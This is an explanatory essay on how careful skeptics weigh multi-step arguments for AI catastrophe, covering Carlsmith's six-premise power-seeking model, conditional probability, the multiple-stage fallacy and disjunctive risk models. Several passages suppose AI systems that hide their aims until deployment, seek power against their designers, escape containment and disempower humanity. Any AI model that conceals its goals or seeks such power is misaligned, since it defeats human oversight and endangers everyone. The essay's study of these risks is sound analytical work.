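# Why multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe persuade or repel careful skeptics

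## What a multi-step argument for AI catastrophe looks like

A multi-step argument reaches its conclusion through several claims, each of which must hold. Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, take this form. Proponents argue that developers will build very capable systems, that some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will then fail to stop them. Each claim is uncertain, and thoughtful readers of the same argument reach very different estimates. Some think a catastrophe is more likely than not, while others put the chance at one in a hundred or well below that. They differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they handle long chains of uncertain claims differently, whatever the subject.

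### Six premises and their product

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most explicit arguments of this kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first made public in April 2021, sets out six premises about the world by 2070 and gives a probability for each.

The premises concern a kind of machine that Carlsmith calls an APS system. It has advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning it plans using a model of the world that covers, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith's concern is misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with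 a system's objectives lead it to seek power its designers never meant it to have.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, assuming the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
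| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. Readers with a different forecast can substitute their own. He gives premise 2 a probability of 80% because planning and strategic awareness look useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised programs do those jobs well enough.

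Premise 3 is harder to judge. Developers using current machine-learning methods look for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control what it aims for. Carlsmith therefore expects a fully safe APS system to be very difficult to build. But the premise also requires that the unsafe versions look good enough to deploy. Ordinary testing should expose many of the problems, and companies have to worry about lawsuits and regulators. A system would need a fairly particular set of incentives to hide its aims until after deployment. Carlsmith gives the premise a 40% probability.

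For premise 4, Carlsmith weighs reckless actors and competitive pressure against the hope that smaller accidents will come first and provoke a response. The probability falls back to 40% for premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith admits to not having thought much about premise 6, but it adds a substantive claim. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Someone who expected AI systems to run the future well could accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth.

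Multiplying the probabilities down the table gives 52% after the second premise (80% of 65%), about 21% after the third, and about 5% after the sixth. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one that begins when somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

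None of the six probabilities is below 40%, and four are well above half, yet their product is about 5%. The product is also sensitive to the individual estimates. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57%, and leaving the other four alone, takes it past 10%. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

### Credence, conditional probability and independence

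Each percentage in the table is a credence, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (so 65% is 0.65). These credences are personal judgments, not frequencies calculated from past AI takeovers. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable and subjective, but gives them anyway because a vague phrase like "significant risk" leaves critics little to disagree with. People in this debate often use the half-joking name p(doom) for someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

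Every credence after the first is also a conditional probability, which is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Mathematicians write the probability of B given A as P(B | A) and define it, wherever A has some chance of being true, by

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule behind the table:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

For a third claim C, the next factor is P(C | A and B), and so on through the sixth premise. The 65% beside premise 4 is therefore the probability that some APS systems do enormous damage, given that such systems are feasible, that the incentives to build them are strong, and that safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Carlsmith thinks the probability "goes up a lot" if premises 2 and 3 are true, since developers would then probably be building dangerous systems that some of the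 developers would be tempted to use.

A reader who forgets to assume the earlier premises when estimating a later one will get the wrong total. Suppose a reader agrees with Carlsmith about AI on every point but, at premise 4, estimates how likely such damage is in general, whether or not the earlier premises hold. That estimate might be 25%. Using it in the product instead of 65% lowers the total from about 5% to about 2%.

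Multiplying unconditional probabilities works when the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of another. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Carlsmith's premises affect one another's probabilities. If safe systems are very hard to build, for example, accidents with unsafe ones are more likely, so a reader has to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

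Together, the six premises form a conjunction, a claim of the form "A and B". A conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts, because whenever the whole is true, each part is true too. So a reader who gives premise 3 a 40% probability, assuming the first two are true, can give all six together at most 40%, however certain the other five seem.

A disjunction has the form "A or B", and it can never be less probable than either part. Carlsmith's argument can be restated as a disjunction in which humanity avoids this particular catastrophe if premise 1, or premise 2, or any other premise fails. On Carlsmith's original credences, the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. Of those 95 points, 35 come from worlds in which APS systems are not feasible by 2070. Another 31 come from worlds in which people can and want to build them, but premise 3 fails.

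Other writers model the danger as a disjunction, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause catastrophe. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, contrasts Carlsmith's model with a disjunctive one from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Both kinds of model simplify, because a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true by itself.

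### Careful skeptics, and what it means to be persuaded

In this report, a careful skeptic is someone who has followed the argument, doubts its conclusion, and can say which step or kind of reasoning they distrust. Such a skeptic may be right or wrong. The term excludes people who dismiss the subject as science fiction without examining the premises.

The philosopher David Thorstad distrusts a particular step. Many arguments for AI catastrophe rely on the claim that agents with a wide variety of goals would all have reason to seek power, and some researchers have tried to support it with formal theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the version of the claim that the argument needs. Distrust can also be more general, directed at a whole kind of reasoning, and people who worry about AI catastrophe can feel it too. Carlsmith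 says he has a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

Which conclusion a skeptic doubts also matters. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real, but disputes the much narrower prediction that humanity could be gone by 2030. A reader could agree with Marcus about 2030 and with Carlsmith about 2070.

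The word "persuaded" needs similar care, because it can refer to three different changes in a reader.

The mildest form of persuasion is a rise in credence. A person who goes from 0.1% to 3% has moved a great deal and still thinks the catastrophe very unlikely. A fall in credence counts too. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports updating "somewhat" after a panel of superforecasters, people picked for their unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, gave the six premises together only 1%.

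Accepting the conclusion goes further, and means believing that the catastrophe will happen, or at least that it probably will. By that standard, Carlsmith's 2021 argument did not persuade Carlsmith, who put the odds at about nineteen to one against. Many other experts also neither accept the conclusion nor dismiss it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

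A reader may also act on the argument by changing jobs, giving money or voting for a regulation. People often act on small probabilities when the loss would be large enough, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. So a reader can act on the argument without accepting its conclusion, or accept the conclusion and do nothing, perhaps because nothing seems likely to help. When critics in the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) called the 5% estimate too low, Carlsmith agreed that a cautious planner should concentrate on the higher estimates, but added that this was a separate project from stating one's best guess.

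Much of the dispute about whether these arguments "work" conflates the three. A proponent who wants more safety research may only need the audience to assign catastrophe a probability of a few percent. A skeptic who thinks they are being asked to believe the world will end will reasonably refuse, even though the two people's probability estimates may be close.

### The puzzle

The dispute remains lively in late 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares two estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, while a panel of AI forecasters puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Harford doubts that trading such figures is a good way to begin the conversation. That same autumn, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker in *An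 Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Many careful readers treat the number of steps in an argument as a reason to believe it less, which is rather surprising given the research on probability judgment. Psychologists have known since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in the early 1980s that people often judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. More generally, people tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctions. If that tendency carries over to arguments about AI, a long argument should convince too easily, because each new step adds detail to the story and readers don't lower their estimate enough to account for the added condition. Readers who share Carlsmith's view of every premise should then end up with a credence in his conclusion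 above 5%.

Those who argued over Carlsmith's draft in 2021 disagreed about whether people were more likely to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that being about 95% sure of no such disaster was far too confident, and suspected that splitting the claim into stages had caused the overconfidence. Gregory Lewis replied that good forecasters often split questions this way. He said people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking about each step in turn lowers their estimates. He added that listing several paths to disaster, none of them too improbable, can mislead people into thinking disaster is highly likely. A reader could make either mistake, overestimating the risk after a vivid story told from start to finish, or perhaps underestimating it after a list of cautious percentages.

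## Multiplying the steps, and when it makes a conclusion look too unlikely

Bensinger suspected that splitting Carlsmith's claim into stages had made the answer too low. If so, the fault did not lie in the multiplication itself. For three claims the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Carlsmith's table applies the same rule, called the chain rule, to six claims. The rule works for any number of claims, independent or not, provided the earlier ones have some chance of being true together. It also works in any order. A forecaster can start with C, then estimate A given C, then B given both, and the product must be the same. If it isn't, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

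A total can therefore be too low for two reasons. The forecaster may have chosen probabilities that are too small, often by forgetting what the earlier steps would imply about the later ones, or may have treated an optional step as a required one. Suppose a traveller has an 80% chance of catching a train and, having caught it, a 70% chance of making a connection. The product, 56%, is the right probability of doing both. But if half of the people who miss the connection can finish the trip by coach, that adds 12 percentage points (80% × 30% × 50%), and the traveller's chance of arriving is 68%. Carlsmith makes a similar allowance by adding a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a premise.

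### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists them: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the narrowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best even odds at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

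By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. With two left, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the forecast to illustrate an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability, which makes the claim look too unlikely.

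Yudkowsky's main charge was that Silver, when estimating Trump's chance of accumulating delegates, probably pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade. He should have pictured a Trump who had already survived months of scrutiny and won early states. Yudkowsky thought this mistake was hard to avoid even for people who know that the probabilities must be conditional, because imagining a surprise changes a person's mind much less than living through one.

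He also blamed a general preference for middling probabilities. The market price of 74% is roughly equivalent to a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. A forecaster who has read about the dangers of overconfidence would hesitate to give numbers that high. Multiplying more modest estimates for each stage then implies great confidence that the whole thing won't happen, and a skeptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

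Yudkowsky's diagnosis also included overlooked alternative routes, though he doubted they had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital gives them more weight. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, which made the sixth stage unnecessary. Removing that stage from Silver's calculation doubles the estimate to about 3%.

The comparison between 25% and 74% is not quite fair to Silver. Long shots sometimes win, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable. By March, bettors knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also how large his victories had been and which rivals had dropped out. In August, a perfect forecaster asked to imagine that Trump had narrowly passed four stages might have given him less than a 74% chance of winning the nomination. Replacing the 25% with the market's 74%, but leaving the first four stages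 at even odds, raises the original estimate only from 2% to 4.6%. If 2% was badly wrong, the probabilities for the early stages were too low as well.

Silver later agreed that it was wrong. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports his explanation that the figure came from no statistical model. He and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers few past contests to learn from. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses Silver's view that he should have started at 10% to 12%. To get 11% out of six equal stages, each needs a probability of about 69%. Few people judging a single stage would have argued much over 50% or 69%, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of seven.

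*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) shows how to catch the error before the result is known. Trump was one of 17 candidates, and each of them had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in early states and collect delegates. If six even-odds hurdles gave Trump a 1 in 64 chance, or about 2%, similar reasoning would give every other candidate about the same. Those 17 chances add up to only about a quarter, when they should total 100% because somebody had to win. An equal share would have been 6%, and Trump was leading in the polls. The paper attributes the error to dependence between stages, since the qualities that help a candidate win one contest also help in the next, and winning creates momentum. This check isn't available for an argument about AI catastrophe, which has no field of rival candidates whose chances must total 100%.

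### How small errors compound

The effect grows quickly beyond six steps. Zack M. Davis worked out an example in a dialogue between two characters who disagree about AI risk. A claim that should have a probability of 0.9 is split into 24 steps, all of which must hold. A forecaster who gives each step 0.95 and treats the steps as independent multiplies them and gets about 0.29, which makes a very likely claim look unlikely. To get 0.9, the forecaster would have to give each step about 0.996, and most people would feel reckless assigning that to two dozen claims about the future.

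A figure of 0.996 per step can be right even when 0.95 looks sensible for each step taken alone. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some shared cause makes all 24 steps certain to succeed, and a 10% chance that the cause is absent and every step is a coin toss. The probability of any one step is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the probability of all 24 is almost exactly 0.9, because 24 coin tosses in a row hardly ever all succeed.

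The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each step on the ones before it. The first step has a probability of 0.95. Its success is a little evidence that the shared cause is present, so the second step, given the first, has a probability of 0.974. The third, given both, has 0.986, and by the seventh the figure is above 0.999. A forecaster who writes 0.95 for every step is right about the first but fails to update the later ones on the earlier successes.

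In the extreme case, one result determines all the others. A reader of Davis's dialogue described a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because after one blue bean the other 99 are certain to be blue. Multiplying together a 1/3 chance for each draw, as if the draws were independent, would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

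Dependence between steps can also make a later step less likely. In Carlsmith's fourth premise, AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and in the fifth they go on to disempower nearly everyone. Damage on that scale makes the fifth premise more likely because it shows that the systems are dangerous, but also less likely because it would alarm governments into acting. A forecaster has to weigh these two effects, since correlation between the steps doesn't by itself justify raising every later probability.

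The error does not always favour the skeptic. In Davis's dialogue, the pessimist may be the one making it. He argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than people, and that humanity is unlikely to handle all of them correctly on the first attempt. The optimist objects that these may not be two dozen separate hazards. Somebody could have used the same method to "prove" that computers would never make pictures people enjoy, since a program would have to get hands right, then birds, then composition, then colour. Image generators learned those things together. A commenter pointed out that their developers also had many harmless failures to learn from, which the pessimist thinks humanity will not get with superhuman AI.

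### What the reviewers' estimates show

A dozen people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for some or all of its premises. Their overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%. One analyst later checked whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise also tended to give high probabilities to the others. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

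The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in that last figure, for good reasons. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they are far from 15 independent tests. Soares gave combined estimates for groups of premises, and the analyst divided them evenly, which guarantees some agreement among Soares's numbers. Thorstad's estimates for two premises were so low (0.1% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% for permanent disempowerment) that they could produce much of the correlation between those premises by themselves. The analyst also worked with log-odds, a scale that magnifies differences near zero.

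Even a flawless version of this result would show only that some reviewers are pessimistic about most premises and others are optimistic about most. It would not show whether the events depend on each other. Suppose Anna gives two premises 20% each, Ben gives them 80% each, and both believe the premises are independent. Their estimates correlate perfectly, yet Anna can correctly multiply hers to get 4%, and Ben can multiply his to get 64%. Carlsmith also already asks for conditional probabilities, so a reviewer who followed the instructions has taken the dependence into account.

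The correlation does matter to a third person who can't decide between the two. If Clara thinks Anna and Ben are equally likely to be right, her probability for both premises together is the average of 4% and 64%, which is 34%. Averaging their views on each premise first would give her 50% and 50%, and multiplying those would give 25%, which is too low. If the first premise turns out true, Clara should suspect that Ben understands the subject better, so her probability for the second premise should rise from 50% to 68%. By the chain rule, she should multiply 50% by 68%, which gives 34%. So anyone pooling a group's forecasts should multiply within each person's set of answers before averaging across people.

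The analyst argues more broadly that people in Clara's position usually estimate the probability of AI catastrophe because somebody disagrees with them. If the early steps come true against a skeptic's expectations, they count in favour of whoever predicted them, even if the skeptic can't see why that person was right. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer, will hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, although the companies have little in common. This is a plausible reason why skeptics might condition too weakly. But the analyst looked for good evidence that multiplying stages systematically gives answers that are too low, and found none. Silver's forecast is a single case, and people remember it because it failed.

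### Uncertainty about the steps themselves

So far each step has had a single probability, but many people would rather give a range, which can spread the product unevenly around its average. Suppose a forecaster is unsure about each of three steps. For each, the right probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and learning one would reveal nothing about the others. The average for each step is 50%, and the average of the product is 12.5%. One combination in eight has 80% at every step, giving a product of 51%. Three in eight give 12.8%, three in eight give 3.2%, and one in eight gives 0.8%. The risk is therefore 3.2% or less in half of the cases, although the average is about four times as high.

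The asymmetry comes from multiplication. One low probability makes the whole product low, and no later step can raise it, because even a certainty only multiplies the running total by one. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's model, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations when reasonable guesses suggest there should be many. They argued that the average number of civilisations can be large even if there is a good chance that ours is the only one.

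Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions covered the steps to a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The survey implied a risk of 18.7% without the random sampling, but about half of the sampled runs gave a risk below 3%, and around one in twenty gave 50% or more. To check that the spread of answers was responsible, Bates repeated the sampling with Carlsmith's original numbers, varying each by no more than 1%, and got nearly the same answer as Carlsmith.

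Bates's headline figure is only 1.6%, but the uncertainty had not removed most of the danger. The figure is the geometric mean of odds, which very low results pull down much further than they pull down an ordinary average. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the odds from all n runs, and converts the result back to a probability. In the three-step example above, the ordinary average is 12.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 7%.

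The simple average is the right one for a person who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 99% of the time. If they toss one at random, they should give heads a 50% chance, even though neither coin has that chance. A person who thinks the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous should also give the enormous cases their full weight in the average. If the computer picks the steps independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so random picking can't lower the average. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%, close to the figure already used by the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose essay contest Bates had entered.

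Some readers defended the geometric mean. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* considered it a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but admitted exceptions and noted that Ord had objected to the idea. But that rule combines forecasters' views, and most of Bates's 5,000 results don't represent any one forecaster's view, because a single run might take its first answer from an optimist and its last from a pessimist.

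This mixing also removes any correlation between a respondent's answers, a weakness Bates acknowledged. In the three-step example, suppose the steps are either all 20% or all 80%. The product is then 0.8% or 51%, and its average is 26%, twice the average when the steps varied separately. The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers are weak evidence that real respondents who give one step a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too. If so, Bates's method would understate the average risk and make the worst cases look too rare.

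The median is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for the credence. Bates argued that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which is worth a great deal of money. In his results, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to gain power.

### When the label replaces the argument

Once a mistake has a name, people can apply the name to arguments that don't make the mistake. Yudkowsky did this in the post that introduced the multiple-stage fallacy. He ended the post by attacking Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman had divided the question into about 30 things that might go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

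Kaufman responded to the charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) and in a reply included in the reposted version of Yudkowsky's essay. He said that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He resented the suggestion that he had wanted a low answer, since he would have loved cryonics to work. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

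Commenters disagreed about this. One thought Yudkowsky still had a point. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen well and staying frozen. If that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make most of the later failures less likely, and nobody could adjust 30 numbers for every such possibility. Another complained that the name doesn't distinguish between accusing someone of splitting a question into stages and accusing them of doing it badly. A third, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters split questions this way all the time.

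The dispute returned a decade later, over AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied with a five-stage estimate of the risk in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He takes the danger seriously and calls even the low risk he estimates insane. He stated most of his numbers as chances that things go well. Converting those to chances that things go badly gives the following path to disaster, in which "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

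| Step towards disaster | Probability, assuming the steps above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near-miss leads people to shut the systems down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered the charge in a footnote. He granted that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and being falsely modest about each. But he argued that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all, and that the fallacy doesn't rule out every staged estimate. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought his case differed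 from Silver's, because a candidate who has got through three stages of a primary will very likely get through the rest, whereas if ordinary training fails, there is still a good chance that better methods will work.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Bentham's Bulldog had avoided the crudest errors. But it is easy to say "this is conditional on the earlier stages," and Harms thought all of Yudkowsky's warnings still applied. He objected especially to a remark that taking "the outside view" on each step, meaning judging it from general experience rather than from its details, would still give a low total. To show the problem, he divided the next hundred years into single years and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each one, given survival until then. That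 sounds cautious for any one year, but it implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

This objection is strong against one passage in the review. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a person who finds the details too hard and puts 50% on each of the five steps, which gives about 3%. If the same person had divided the same story into ten steps and put 50% on each, the answer would have been about 0.1%. Ignorance can't justify both numbers, since nothing about AI has changed between them. If a person's real view is "I don't know", their conclusion ends up depending on how many steps the story is divided into.

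The table's actual figures are harder to dismiss because Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons for each of them. A critic has to check whether those reasons still hold under the assumptions above them in the table. At least one is weaker under those assumptions. He expects better alignment methods to succeed partly because developers can steer an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the behaviour they want. But the third step assumes that ordinary training, which relies heavily on such rewards, has already failed. Other reasons are less affected, such as tools for inspecting what happens inside a system, or help from AI with the research itself. A reader who raised the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. Raising the next step from 40% to 60% as well would bring it to 7.8%.

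The first two steps multiply to 27%, so a reader who accepts those figures will stay far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares even if everything after the failure of ordinary training is certain. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary training will produce safe systems. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance at 70% and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares put it at about zero. Applying the chain rule or naming a fallacy can't settle that dispute, which is about machine learning.

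Harms also multiplied steps when it suited his case. For a near-miss to save humanity, he wrote, an AI system has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrowed his opponent's line about giving each step an 80% chance, which would put the overall chance at about 33%, compared with the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog had allowed. These steps raise the same questions as Silver's stages. People who had united against a dangerous AI system and beaten it would be much more likely than people today to support a ban, and a temporary ban might be enough if researchers used the time well. A commenter on Harms's essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, added that if disaster requires many things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it.

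That holds for a single path to disaster, but Harms also complained that the table covers only one. A small group might use an obedient AI system to commit an atrocity. One rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe, or people might lose control gradually, with no attack for anyone to notice. Bentham's Bulldog had covered some of this in a separate estimate, giving about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, roughly three times the figure at the bottom of his table.

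## Counting routes to disaster and chances to stop it

Harms thought an estimate of AI risk should count several routes to disaster. Nate Soares goes further: he thinks most of the ways the future could go end in ruin, and that humanity survives only under a narrow set of conditions. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within the lifetimes of people now living. In July 2022 he wrote that people kept misreading him. They thought he saw catastrophe as the outcome that required narrow conditions, and they couldn't understand his confidence.

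Soares argues that many things have to go right to avoid disaster. There has to be some way of using early AI systems that protects the world, and a leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced system to study. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, while the team avoids splits and leaks. Soares lists about sixteen such requirements but admits that some can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might save a badly run team.

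De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, connects this picture with Carlsmith's:

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B).

If A and B are two routes to disaster, humanity escapes only if neither happens. Every disjunctive case for disaster is therefore a conjunctive case for survival, with one step for each route. A person with consistent probabilities will get the same answer from both framings.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, agrees that the framing shouldn't matter but suspects that it does. He points out that good players of strategy board games think about "win conditions", positions from which they can expect to win. Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe happens, not how the world reaches a position where catastrophe is very unlikely. Lifland thinks this lowers people's estimates because they picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and consider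 whether it would take over, but lasting safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. A high probability may then be correct, but people hesitate to give one because it feels overconfident.

Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would cover too much, including the misuse of obedient systems and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that the report might have emphasized this more. Lifland's claim about bias is plausible, but no experiment supports it. His own estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, so someone who already has all those developers in mind can use the format without getting a low answer. The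 64% is also fragile, because real developers copy one another's methods and a near-disaster at one company would change what the others did.

### What ten routes add up to

The total chance of disaster depends on how the routes to it are related, as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of disaster. If the ten always happen together or not at all, the chance of disaster is 10%. If no two can happen together, the ten chances add up to 100% and disaster is certain.

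Routes to AI catastrophe probably have causes in common. Suppose all ten routes require an AI system that can defeat every human defence. If there is a 12% chance that someone builds one, and each route then has a five in six chance of happening, each route still has a 10% chance overall (12% × 5/6). But the chance that at least one happens is just under 12%, because none can happen unless the system is built. An eleventh route of the same kind would add almost nothing to the total.

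Working through the routes in order gives the same total. The first has a 10% chance. If it doesn't happen, that is evidence that no such system exists, so the second has only a 1.9% chance. If the second doesn't happen either, the third has a 0.3% chance. Using 10% at every step is a mistake because it doesn't condition on the earlier routes not happening.

One blogger has called the resulting error a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. It makes an event look too likely by dividing it into many routes, any one of which is enough, and slightly overestimating the probability of each. The original fallacy, by contrast, underestimates the probabilities of many required steps. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 26%. Estimating each at 10%, which still sounds modest, raises the total to 65%. The blogger adds that people seldom do this calculation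 openly, and instead call the case for disaster "disjunctive" and leave the audience to assume that the total must be high. A disjunctive argument avoids this error if its estimates are accurate.

Soares anticipated this objection and accepts that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one of them is more likely to meet the rest. If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet them all, survival has at least a 10% chance however many items are on the list. He thinks humanity is unlikely to become that competent, and cites the US government's early handling of COVID-19, when it obstructed private testing. His confidence therefore depends mainly on one judgment about human institutions, and much less on the number of requirements than it first appears. A reader who is more hopeful about those institutions can accept every item on the list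 and still reject the 90%.

A commenter found another shared cause that Soares had left out. Soares's list assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If a reader gives that premise a 30% probability, the total for all the routes that depend on it can't exceed 30%. The reply was that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for science, and in the board game Go, machines went from their first win against a professional to being unbeatable in about a year. These are reasons to give the premise a high probability, but the argument still depends on it.

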